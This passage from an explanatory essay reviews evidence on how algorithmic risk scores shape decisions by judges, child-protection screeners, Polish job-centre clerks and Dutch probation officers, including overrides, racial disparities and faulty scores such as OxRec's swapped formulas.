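The most successful 10% of judges had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because they used facts the algorithm didn't have, such as a defendant's ties to the community. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The most successful judges made better decisions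 than the ones it predicted for them, so they must have been getting something useful from the rest of the case. The other judges did worse than their predicted decisions, which suggests that they were mainly adding noise.

After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. The more successful judges largely ignored such events.

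The majority's overrides widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested, while the good judges' overrides generally narrowed it. The data therefore do not support the defence that the majority were giving up some accuracy for racial fairness.

The study's main weakness is that its results depend heavily on extrapolation. Without any assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers got similar results with several extrapolation methods, but each relies on an assumption about how defendants would have behaved if a more lenient court had released them.

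The Wisconsin trial, in which the recommendations did worse than judges working alone, assessed a different tool and a different decision, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. The Wisconsin researchers looked at cash bail, which the PSA's recommendations called for too often. The mid-Atlantic tool never recommended money bail, although judges in that city imposed it in about 47% of cases. Whether judges should override a tool less often depends on the tool and on the judge.

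### Why some judges ignore the score

Stevenson and Doleac write in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society that some judges follow a tool's recommendations most of the time and others only rarely. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Figures like these don't explain why judges differ.

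Sino Esthappan (2024) studied four large American criminal courts and found that judges used risk scores selectively, in ways that protected their own legitimacy. A judge has to appear both consistent and attentive to each defendant, and a score can help her appear consistent but make her seem less attentive. Selective use also makes a score's influence hard to observe. If a judge cites the score only when it supports her decision, people who listen to her hearings will think she relies on it more than she does.

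Dasha Pruss (2023) found much stronger resistance in Pennsylvania, where she interviewed 23 judges and other officials about a new sentencing tool. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss thinks this was mainly because of how the courts worked, rather than algorithm aversion. Counties differed in when they ordered a report on an offender before sentencing. The state's sentencing commission had repeatedly changed the tool in response to years of objections, and communication with judges about it was poor.

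Interviews with 23 people cannot measure how much a tool changes sentences across a state, and judges may be influenced by something they dismiss in conversation. In the dice experiment, the roll influenced judges who did not think dice should affect a sentence. But a score cannot anchor a judge who never looks at it, and the laboratory experiments do not account for this because they showed every participant the number.

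### Override rates in Spain

Figures for two Spanish tools seem to show the opposite of what Pruss found. The prison service in Catalonia uses RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent, and judges may see its results when they decide on parole. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagree with RisCanvi in only 3.2% of cases, a figure that is widely quoted. VioGén helps Spanish police estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. Eticas, a non-profit that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept VioGén's automatic result in 95% of cases.

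Both numbers are agreement rates for prison staff and police officers, so they are not direct evidence about judges, and they don't measure influence on anyone. People still often cite them as evidence that officials obey algorithms. In each system, the official also answers the questions from which the tool calculates its result. An officer who thinks a man is dangerous may answer an unclear question in line with that view, and then have no need to override a result that already reflects her opinion.

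VioGén's figure is even harder to interpret because officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. If officers thought the level was too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 10%, they could change it only in the first group. The records would then show 95% agreement, although officers agreed in only 85% of cases.

Kentucky's judges rejected the recommendation more often than they followed it, but it still changed about 15% of their decisions. Officers almost never depart from VioGén's result, but that doesn't show whether its influence on them is large or close to zero.

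### Results of the field studies

| Study | Design | Influence found | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson, Kentucky bail | Before and after a 2011 law, over 1 million cases | Large change in bail decisions, small rise in releases | Faded over time |
| Albright, Kentucky bail | New recommendation with the same prediction, about 131,000 cases | 30% to 40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases | Data end two years after the law |
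| Stevenson and Doleac, Virginia sentencing | Cut-offs, and comparison with ineligible offenders | 6 points less incarceration just below the nonviolent cut-off, but no overall change for nonviolent offenders | Use declined |
| Imai and colleagues, Wisconsin bail | Randomised trial in one county | Little overall effect | Not established |
| Angelova and colleagues, mid-Atlantic bail | Cut-off, and random assignment of cases to about 60 judges | Release rate nearly 14 points lower when the tool recommended detention | Present about a decade after scores began |
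| Esthappan, four American courts | Qualitative study of judges | Selective use; size not measured | Not measured |
| Pruss, Pennsylvania sentencing | 23 interviews | Judges mostly ignored the tool | Not measured |
| RisCanvi and VioGén, Spain | Records of staff and police overrides | Unknown; agreement of about 97% and 95% | Not measured |

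## How much do risk scores change decisions in social services?

A risk score might influence staff at a child protection hotline more than a judge at a bail hearing, because the staff have less other information to weigh against it. The judge decides about one person, who is often in the room, while hotline staff use a phone call and old records to decide about families they have never met. They also cannot send an investigator to every family. Job centres that use scores to sort unemployed people face a similar shortage of time and money.

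### How Allegheny County's hotline uses its score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a screener in Allegheny County recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) describes how the AFST changed this work. Until the county introduced the tool in August 2016, screeners relied on their professional judgement. They could look up a family's earlier foster care placements or arrests in the county's records, but they had little guidance on how to use this information, and the county could not check whether they had looked. They almost never learned what later happened to a family, so they had little chance to improve.

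Screeners now read the report and the records before running the AFST, which calculates a score for every child in the home and shows the highest. In most cases the screener sees a number from 1 to 20 and no recommendation. If the score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, a "High Risk Protocol" notice appears instead of the number. Investigation is then the default, and a supervisor must approve closing the report. For low scores in families with older children, a notice recommends closing the report, but the screener can still investigate without approval. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

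Staff who decide about the highest-scoring families therefore respond to a label and a recommendation without seeing the number. Overriding the tool to close a report also takes more effort than overriding it to investigate one.

### Eubanks's objection and the county's reply

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that the AFST was training the staff whose judgement it was supposed to support. She reports that screeners had asked to change their own risk ratings after seeing the score. A manager told her that when a screener's research and the score disagree, the screener has usually missed something. She also objects that the tool draws on records of public services, which poor families use more than families who can pay for private help.

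The county replies that the score supplements its staff's judgement rather than replacing it, because people still make every decision. The 39% override rate for flagged reports doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show what staff would have done without the flag.

The manager's advice may be sound. It could help a screener notice something she overlooked in the file, and even if she finds nothing, the score may be more accurate than she is. But she has heard the caller's account and may know something important that the score leaves out.

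Records from before and after August 2016 support Eubanks's claim that the tool changed decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that investigations increased mainly among families with the highest scores. They also cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in which screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the county began using the tool, though less so when a technical fault had produced a wrong score. The increase among the highest-scoring families could come from the score, the default or the need for a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County introduced the prediction and the recommendation together, whereas in Kentucky the prediction stayed the same, so Albright could separate the recommendation's effect.

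### Did the tool widen racial disparities?

About half of the reports that Allegheny County receives involve a Black child, although only 13% of its population is Black. Critics feared that a tool trained on the county's records would make this disparity worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this with about 91,000 reports from 2010 to 2020 on which screeners had a choice. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool, the AFST, under contract with the county. They disclose this and state that the county did not commission the analysis.

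Before the county introduced the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 2.0 points. Among families with the same score and similar circumstances, the gap was 5.9 points and fell by 2.7. The gap fell most among the highest-scoring families, by 8.8 points from 10.6. The researchers' graphs suggest that this was largely because the county began to investigate more high-scoring white families.

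The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, but other changes in those years could have affected Black and white families differently. For example, the opioid crisis mainly affected white communities, so the researchers adjusted for reports that mentioned drugs or alcohol. They also found no clear sign that the two groups' investigation rates had been diverging before 2016.

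Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), who did not build the tool, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, they found that relying on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) alone would have led to Black children being investigated at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, and that workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for factors the tool could not take into account.

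The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool acting alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the county has never let the tool decide alone. Subtracting the 2.0 points they found from the original gap of 10.9 leaves 8.9, almost exactly the gap that Cheng and colleagues found for workers with the tool.

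A tool can narrow the racial gap in investigation rates even when following its scores alone would widen it. Suppose 40 of 100 Black families and 20 of 100 white families have high scores. Without the tool, workers investigate 65% of high-scoring Black families and 55% of high-scoring white families, along with 40% of other Black families and 35% of other white families. With the tool, they investigate 70% of high-scoring families of either race, and the other rates stay the same. The gap falls from 11 percentage points to 10. If workers followed the scores alone, they would investigate every high-scoring family and no others, and the gap would be 20 points.

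| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without the tool | 50 | 39 | 11 |
| Workers with the tool | 52 | 42 | 10 |
| The tool alone | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The tool narrows the gap here because workers had been treating families with the same score differently. It would create a larger gap on its own because more Black families have high scores. Neither study shows whether those scores reflect real differences in danger to children or differences in how often neighbours and officials have reported and investigated the families.

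Racial gaps also shrank after the investigation stage. Before the tool, the county was 5.9 percentage points more likely to open a case after investigating a family if the family was Black. Opening a case means continued contact with social workers. The tool reduced that gap by 5.2 points. The gap in the share of investigations that led to a child's removal within three months was 3.9 points and fell by 3.1. The results were similar when the researchers checked them using reports that state law requires the county to investigate, where the score could not affect the screening decision.

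These later figures are harder to interpret. Investigators never saw the score, so the change must come from which families they were sent to. If an agency removes children from 9 of 100 families it investigates, and then also investigates 20 milder cases without removing any children, its removal rate drops from 9% to 7.5% even though the same 9 families have lost their children. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the tool may have had a similar effect by flagging Black families whom workers would otherwise have left alone. They also suggest that earlier visits may have allowed the county to help families before removal became necessary. They do not claim that the smaller gaps left children or parents better off.

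### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly assigned families to be assessed with or without a score, which let them measure how the scores affected children. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large, mostly white county in Colorado and included 4,681 children. Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the tool, and the centre supplied the scores and the record of which families were in each group. Grimon and Mills do not list themselves among the tool's developers.

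In this county, teams of about five workers meet on weekday mornings and have to agree unanimously on whether to investigate each report. After the team heard the caller's allegations, one member, usually the supervisor, looked the family up in the tool. For families in the intervention group, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and emphasised the highest, while for families in the control group it showed no score. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again. Workers did not have to look at the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

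The score estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. It is based mainly on the household's history with child protection and does not include the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of that history, so the tool mostly added a summary. The screen also showed the estimated chance of removal, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Workers knew that the chances rose unevenly, but they seem to have discussed only the score. A score of 15 looks close to 20, although a child with a 20 is more than three times as likely to be removed.

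Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which do not depend on what the agency notices or decides. Before the trial, they chose six kinds of hospital visit that are more common among maltreated children. All six became less frequent when workers had access to the score.

| Type of visit | Per 100 children without the score | Per 100 children with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
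| High-priority admission | 54.3 | 47.4 | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | 13.2 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | 12.1 | 0.34 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| Intentional injury | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.59 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. None of the six results meets that standard, including the 21% fall in injuries that the paper's summary highlights. An index combining all six narrowly meets it (p = 0.046), but Grimon and Mills had not specified in advance how they would combine the outcomes. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, with p-values up to 0.10.

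The effect was largest among the most seriously affected children. The share with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison either. There was no reliable change in hotline reports or removals from home. The score probably prevented some harm, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

### Why workers did not simply follow the score

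The score did not lead workers to investigate more families, either overall or among those with high scores. Both groups investigated about 30% of children, and a child's score had almost no bearing on the decision. Someone who looked only at how often decisions matched the score would have concluded that it had no influence.

But the score does seem to have changed which families the workers chose to investigate. Among children they decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later had fewer harm-related hospital visits, which suggests that workers were better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in this group, compared with 6% in the control group. The investigators did not normally know the score, so they were probably visiting children who were in more danger.

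Workers' training included cases in which following the score mechanically would be wrong. State law requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may have a score of 20, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

Another visit may also do little for a high-scoring family. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. Suppose a visit would lower one child's risk of harm from 40% to 38%, because social workers already see the family every week, and another's from 15% to 5%, because a violent relative has just moved in and nobody knows. The second visit would prevent five times as much harm, but a tool that ranks children by risk would put the first child higher. Grimon and Mills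 think workers may have chosen families partly by how much a visit would help.

Notes from the meetings give some idea of how a summary of the past might have helped. Teams that could see the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes or at least 15 minutes of discussion. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

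This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because the researchers looked for patterns in the notes after the fact. They also cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider a family's history. If so, the display would have helped even though workers neither deferred to the score nor learned much from it.

The county's use of teams may also have mattered. A worker inclined to accept a score has to persuade four colleagues, whereas an Allegheny screener needs only her supervisor's agreement. Grimon and Mills had no individual workers to compare with the teams, and they could not tell whether larger teams prevented more harm than smaller ones.

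### Disparities in the trial

The trial's evidence on inequality is much weaker than its evidence on harm. In the control group, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had significantly more harm-related hospital visits than other children. Access to the score appeared to cut these differences and a similar one for Black children by 50% to 80%, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups combined, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a problem with a software command.

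The trial's most striking result concerns Black children with below-average scores. Without the tool, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with similar scores. When workers had the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. This agrees with the Allegheny study, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in the comparison had as few as 23, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

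Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the 30% of children with the highest scores had been investigated, without workers deciding. Hispanic and low-income children would have faced many more investigations than they did when workers decided, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. This supports Eubanks's worry about poor families when decisions rest on scores alone, and it is consistent with what Cheng and colleagues found for race.

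The trial also bears on Allegheny's default. In the control group, children who scored 20 but whose cases workers chose not to investigate later suffered much more harm than average, so a rule requiring a visit might have helped them. When workers could see the score, similar children did only slightly worse than average. Grimon and Mills conclude that compulsory investigation would add little once workers can see the score, at least in a county where teams discuss every report.

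### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found smaller effects in another large county in the western United States. The county introduced a risk score in December 2021, but its software could display the score only to the screening teams that met in the morning. This let the study compare them with the afternoon teams, which worked without the score. The data cover about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each of one child on one report.

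Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to use a less formal track for more of the low-risk families they did investigate. There was no similar effect on high-risk families. The changes faded over time, even though teams were by then looking at the score more often. Teams may have learned from the score, or they may have begun to disregard it.

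The colour of the score may itself have affected decisions. Families just over the line between "high" (orange) and "very high" (red) were more likely to be investigated, and more likely to be investigated formally, than families just below it. Most of the other cut-offs made no difference, and families just over the line between "very low" and "low" were unexpectedly less likely to be investigated, so chance may explain some of this pattern.

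The study is much less reliable than the Colorado trial, despite its size. According to its summary, it compares morning and afternoon teams before and after December 2021, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. The main estimates use only about 6,800 or 22,800 observations. The larger effects come from comparing cases where teams used the score with cases where they did not, and the families in these two groups may have differed in other ways.

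Morning and afternoon teams also differed in other ways. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk was the same. If the score reduced investigations, other differences between the teams must have more than offset the reduction. The researchers adjust for the type of report and the supervisor, but with differences this large, factors they did not measure could easily produce a modest effect.

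This tool's description closely matches that of the tool in the Colorado trial, including its method, training years and AUC of 0.76, so Vaithianathan's centre probably built it too. She has therefore helped build or study the tools in all three places. The results do not seem promotional, since one study does not describe smaller disparities as an improvement and another reports that the effects wore off. Still, more evaluations by people with no connection to the tools would be valuable.

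### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Job centres use scores to decide who gets help, and a case from Poland shows how rarely staff may override a computer. In 2014 the government began to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Jędrzej Niklas explains in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* that the system used 24 pieces of information. Eight came from registration, including age, gender and disability, and the rest came from an interview. The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose each answer from a list. The question about what mainly kept the person from returning to work had 22 possible answers. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch, and the total determined the profile.

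| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I: close to finding work | 2% to 5% | Little attention, but possibly training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II: needs help but seems promising | About two thirds | The widest range of programmes |
| III: serious difficulties, such as illness or addiction | About 30% | Very little in practice |

The result therefore mattered a great deal to someone on the border between the second and third profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. Their best protection was often a clerk who was willing to change the result.

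Clerks could accept or reject the computer's choice, but early statistics suggest that they changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, most lacked time to consider each result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The ministry had presented the profile as advice but also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, so a clerk who often used her discretion might have seemed to be undermining the reform.

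The clerks agreed with the computer 99% of the time, but their own accounts suggest that this wasn't because they trusted it completely. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. A clerk who accepts a profile because ten people are waiting, or because she fears her supervisor, is avoiding the extra time or trouble of an override rather than deferring to the computer.

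Clerks could also steer the result through the answers they chose, like the Spanish police officers who fill in VioGén. Niklas found that clerks' use of the result varied with the culture of the office. In many places they effectively followed the computer's result, in others they treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some clerks adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Some unemployed people also learned to game the interview, which became easier after the digital rights group Panoptykon obtained and published the questions and scoring rules.

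The Polish figures cannot measure the computer's influence, but the clerks' reasons suggest that at least some unwanted profiles went unchallenged. The consequences were probably worst for people who already had the least chance of finding work. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the scoring rules treated women differently from men, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile. After the audit and a 2018 court ruling against the system, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

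*How Context Matters*, a later mixed-methods study of the Polish job centres, also looks beyond the psychology of individual clerks. It finds that how well staff supervise an algorithm depends on the policy behind it, the organisation they work in, their professional role and the technology itself. The Colorado teams had an advantage in several of these respects, because they had been trained to disagree with the score, could discuss each family with colleagues and faced no penalty for ignoring the tool. A Polish clerk who rejected a profile had to find the time and accept the risk herself.

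## Do people notice when a score is wrong?

Officials who are free to override a score can still find it hard to tell when it is wrong. In the Netherlands and Allegheny County, staff used miscalculated scores for years without realising that the software was faulty. Allegheny's screeners nevertheless often decided as if they had seen the correct score. Nobody has checked whether Dutch probation officers did the same.

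### How OxRec went wrong

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the probation service's software had used each formula for the wrong group since the service adopted the tool in 2018. Predictions were therefore too low for prisoners and too high for other clients.

The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, these people still got the prisoners' formula, so the two mistakes cancelled out for them. In a third mistake, drug misuse added 0.512 instead of 0.571 to the total for general reoffending.

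In the original Swedish version of OxRec, severe mental illness, such as psychosis, raised the predicted risk, but the Dutch version leaves it out and calculates every score as if the client had no such illness. Because officers answer a general question about mental health problems, they could easily assume that the score reflects a client's psychosis.

The inspectorate estimated the combined effect of the programming mistakes and the omitted traits by running every possible set of answers, over 2.9 million, through both the faulty version and the version the developers had intended.

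| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Label too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Label too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The errors for violence were smaller because OxRec's two formulas differ less for violent offences, so swapping them did less damage.

These percentages describe combinations of answers, not clients, so a rare combination, such as a married woman of 75 with a high income and two years in detention, counts as much as a common one. The inspectorate estimates that about 21% of the labels for general reoffending were wrong, but the share among real clients could be higher or lower. "Correct" means only that a label matches the developers' formula, which is a mediocre predictor of reoffending in the Netherlands.

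In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year. Their verdicts matched its result in 78% of cases and differed in the other 22%. About 21% of its general labels were wrong, but these figures don't show whether officers caught the errors, because the labels they rejected could all have been correct. If officers were no more likely to reject a wrong label than a correct one, they accepted a wrong label in about 16% of cases (0.78 × 0.21).

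### Why officers might have trusted it

The probation service's training encouraged officers to trust OxRec. A podcast from its training academy told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. Some professionals do predict that badly, including the Pennsylvania parole interviewers, but that isn't evidence that Dutch officers do. The podcast also recommended that officers use both OxRec and their own judgement, and other training material told them they could depart from the score.

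The podcast also suggested that when OxRec rates a client "low" and the officer thinks "medium", the officer could check whether the percentage is only a point or two from "medium" and adjust their own judgement accordingly. But OxRec's predictions for general reoffending were typically off by about five points, so a gap of one or two points meant little. If the software showed 27% for a client whose correct figure was 32%, an officer following this advice could have abandoned a "medium" judgement that matched the correct label.

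Officers saw OxRec's result just before they gave their own judgment, which the inspectorate warns could lead to anchoring. They could not see how the tool weighted each factor. Officers who disagreed with the result had to give reasons, but nobody had taught them enough about how OxRec worked to judge which clients it was less reliable for.

Some officers told the inspectorate that they had to think and explain less with OxRec. Others said they still had to justify their estimate in full. An earlier analysis by Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the client's criminal record were the factors most closely related to officers' verdicts, and that the score was the closest for violence. Like the agreement rate, this finding does not show that OxRec influenced the verdicts.

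The inspectorate interviewed only five officers, and it did not investigate whether the wrong scores changed any advice or sentence. The agreement rate also does not suggest that officers sensed a problem. The software for the service's sexual offence tools had no such faults, and officers agreed with those tools in 82% of cases, only slightly more often than with OxRec.

### The suspension of OxRec

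The inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). Officers still assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, but safeguards such as a check by a colleague have replaced the score. The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking the software in full and making other improvements.

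A member of parliament asked why the service had not stopped using OxRec sooner. The government replied that suspending OxRec affected many officers' daily work, and that the service needed time to make new arrangements so that the quality of its advice would not suffer (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). The government expected to report on progress in autumn 2026.

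A director of the Dutch probation service said she could understand if people now doubted its risk assessment tools, according to the news agency report *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V* (ANP). The Dutch council for the judiciary stressed that probation advice is only one of the things judges consider in sentencing. But Victim Support Netherlands pointed out that a wrong estimate can lead to earlier leave or lighter supervision (ANP, *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*).

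The government also told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults changed officers' advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement. That is true of individual cases, but researchers might still be able to estimate the average effect. For example, if officers had been following the labels, their verdicts on prisoners should have become harsher once the service corrected the swap. If the service has kept officers' answers, researchers could also recalculate old scores and compare clients who had the same displayed score but different correct ones. A team in Pittsburgh has made this kind of comparison for Allegheny County's screening tool.

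### Missing histories in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the AFST's software sometimes read nonzero values in the county's records as zeros. For example, a family with four earlier reports of neglect might get a score as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high.

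The researchers used the correct records to recalculate the scores for 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 on which screeners had a choice, then compared those scores with the screeners' decisions. A few recalculated scores may also have included facts learned only after the call, such as who had harmed the child, but the researchers thought this mattered less than the zeros.

At the time, the highest-scoring families got a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigating. Staff still closed 34% of all reports with this label and 43% of those that had it by mistake, so they were somewhat better than chance at spotting wrong labels. But they investigated the other 57% of wrongly labelled families, though they would probably have investigated some of them anyway.

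Screeners did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. After investigating, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

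These results do not show that screeners noticed any errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it. A screener who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would have produced much the same pattern. She would have investigated a family with a long history because of that history, without asking why its score was only 12.

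In the 2020 study, the county investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the "mandatory" label before the tool was introduced, and 71% afterwards. This increase is hard to explain. If the label had caused it, there should have been little or no increase among families who qualified but didn't get the label because their displayed score was too low. Yet screeners investigated these families about as often as families with the label, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Perhaps the tool led screeners to study every family's records more carefully, or perhaps the families with the largest errors were the most worrying to begin with.

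### What the screeners could see

Screeners had two sources of information that could make up for a wrong score. The first was the phone call, where they heard the caller's account of what had happened to the child, which the score did not include. They might also notice the caller's tone or background noises. The second was ClientView, the county's record system, which still showed the entries that the scoring software had misread as zeros. Many screeners had practice interpreting these records because they had worked at the hotline before it had a score.

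The tool did not display the facts behind a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of those facts might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have seen a zero next to a family she knew had a long record. But they also think screeners might have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records.

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared reports with the same displayed score and took account of the allegations, the supervisor and the month. Screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely when it was too high.

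Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about not missing a child in danger than about avoiding an unnecessary visit. Another explanation is that screeners have less evidence to go on when a score is too high. A screener who finds four earlier reports in a file has a clear reason to worry, but a file rarely contains proof that a family is safe.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland that found the reverse pattern. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. People may be quicker to correct the kind of mistake that troubles them more.

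An unnoticed fault can also mislead researchers. Among families with the same displayed score, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate if a child was Black. But displayed scores were more often too high for white families, and once Cheng and Chouldechova took account of these errors, the gap fell to 0.2 percentage points. After the county fixed the fault, the gap was 5.5 percentage points, but it largely disappeared when the researchers compared reports that were similar in their allegations and other features.

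### Did experience help?

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners who had never worked without the tool would be worse at handling its errors. Cheng and Chouldechova therefore divided the county's 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards, the 16 junior screeners had started later, and the other 49 were temporary.

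Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. Each additional point raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior screeners. But all three groups handled underestimated scores about equally well. For reports without the "mandatory" label, an underestimate raised the chance of an investigation by 14 or 15 percentage points in every group.

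This suggests that even new screeners could look up a family's records and recognise a worrying history. The study had no good measure of which decisions were right, so it does not show that experience is useless. Senior screeners also investigated more families at almost every score, possibly because supervisors gave them more complicated cases.

### Agreeing without much thought

Information that contradicts a score helps only if people look at it. *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) describes an experiment in which an expert system gave people wrong advice on several cases. Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the advice every time. They said they had made less mental effort than the others, remembered less afterwards and thought the cases were easier.

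Dijkstra concludes that the people who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system. This is plausible, but he did not randomly assign who would make an effort, so these people may also have differed from the rest in ability or interest. Even those who disagreed once may have accepted most of the wrong advice. The advice may also have made the cases seem easy, as it did in the earlier experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, which would have given people little reason to check the answer.

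Professional training does not prevent this. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues in which doctors interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Correct computer advice made the doctors more accurate, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were with no advice. They had the whole recording and could have checked the advice against it.

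### Which errors people catch

Large errors are easier to notice than small ones. A screener may be surprised by a score of 6 for a family with a long history of neglect, but an officer can't tell from the particulars of a client whether his risk is 39% or 34%.

Whether people notice a wrong score also depends on the kind of error. The Allegheny software often left out facts that screeners could find in the records. OxRec's main fault was in its formula. The Dutch officers had entered the facts themselves and knew them well, but to spot the error they would have had to know how much each fact should count. People are bad at judging this, as the pathologists' overall ratings of biopsies showed, so the officers may have had no way of seeing that a client's percentage was wrong.

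The omission of severe mental illness from OxRec was different, because an officer may well know that a client has psychosis. She could have allowed for it if someone had told her that the score left it out.

A fault that has been there from the start is also hard to notice. Officers might have questioned a sudden drop in OxRec's predictions for prisoners, but the formulas had been swapped since 2018, so they had never seen the software work properly. The developers' tests on Dutch data could not reveal the swap either, because they checked the formula before the service put it into its own software. The inspectorate found the fault by examining the program code. Working out a few invented cases by hand from the published formula would probably have revealed it too.

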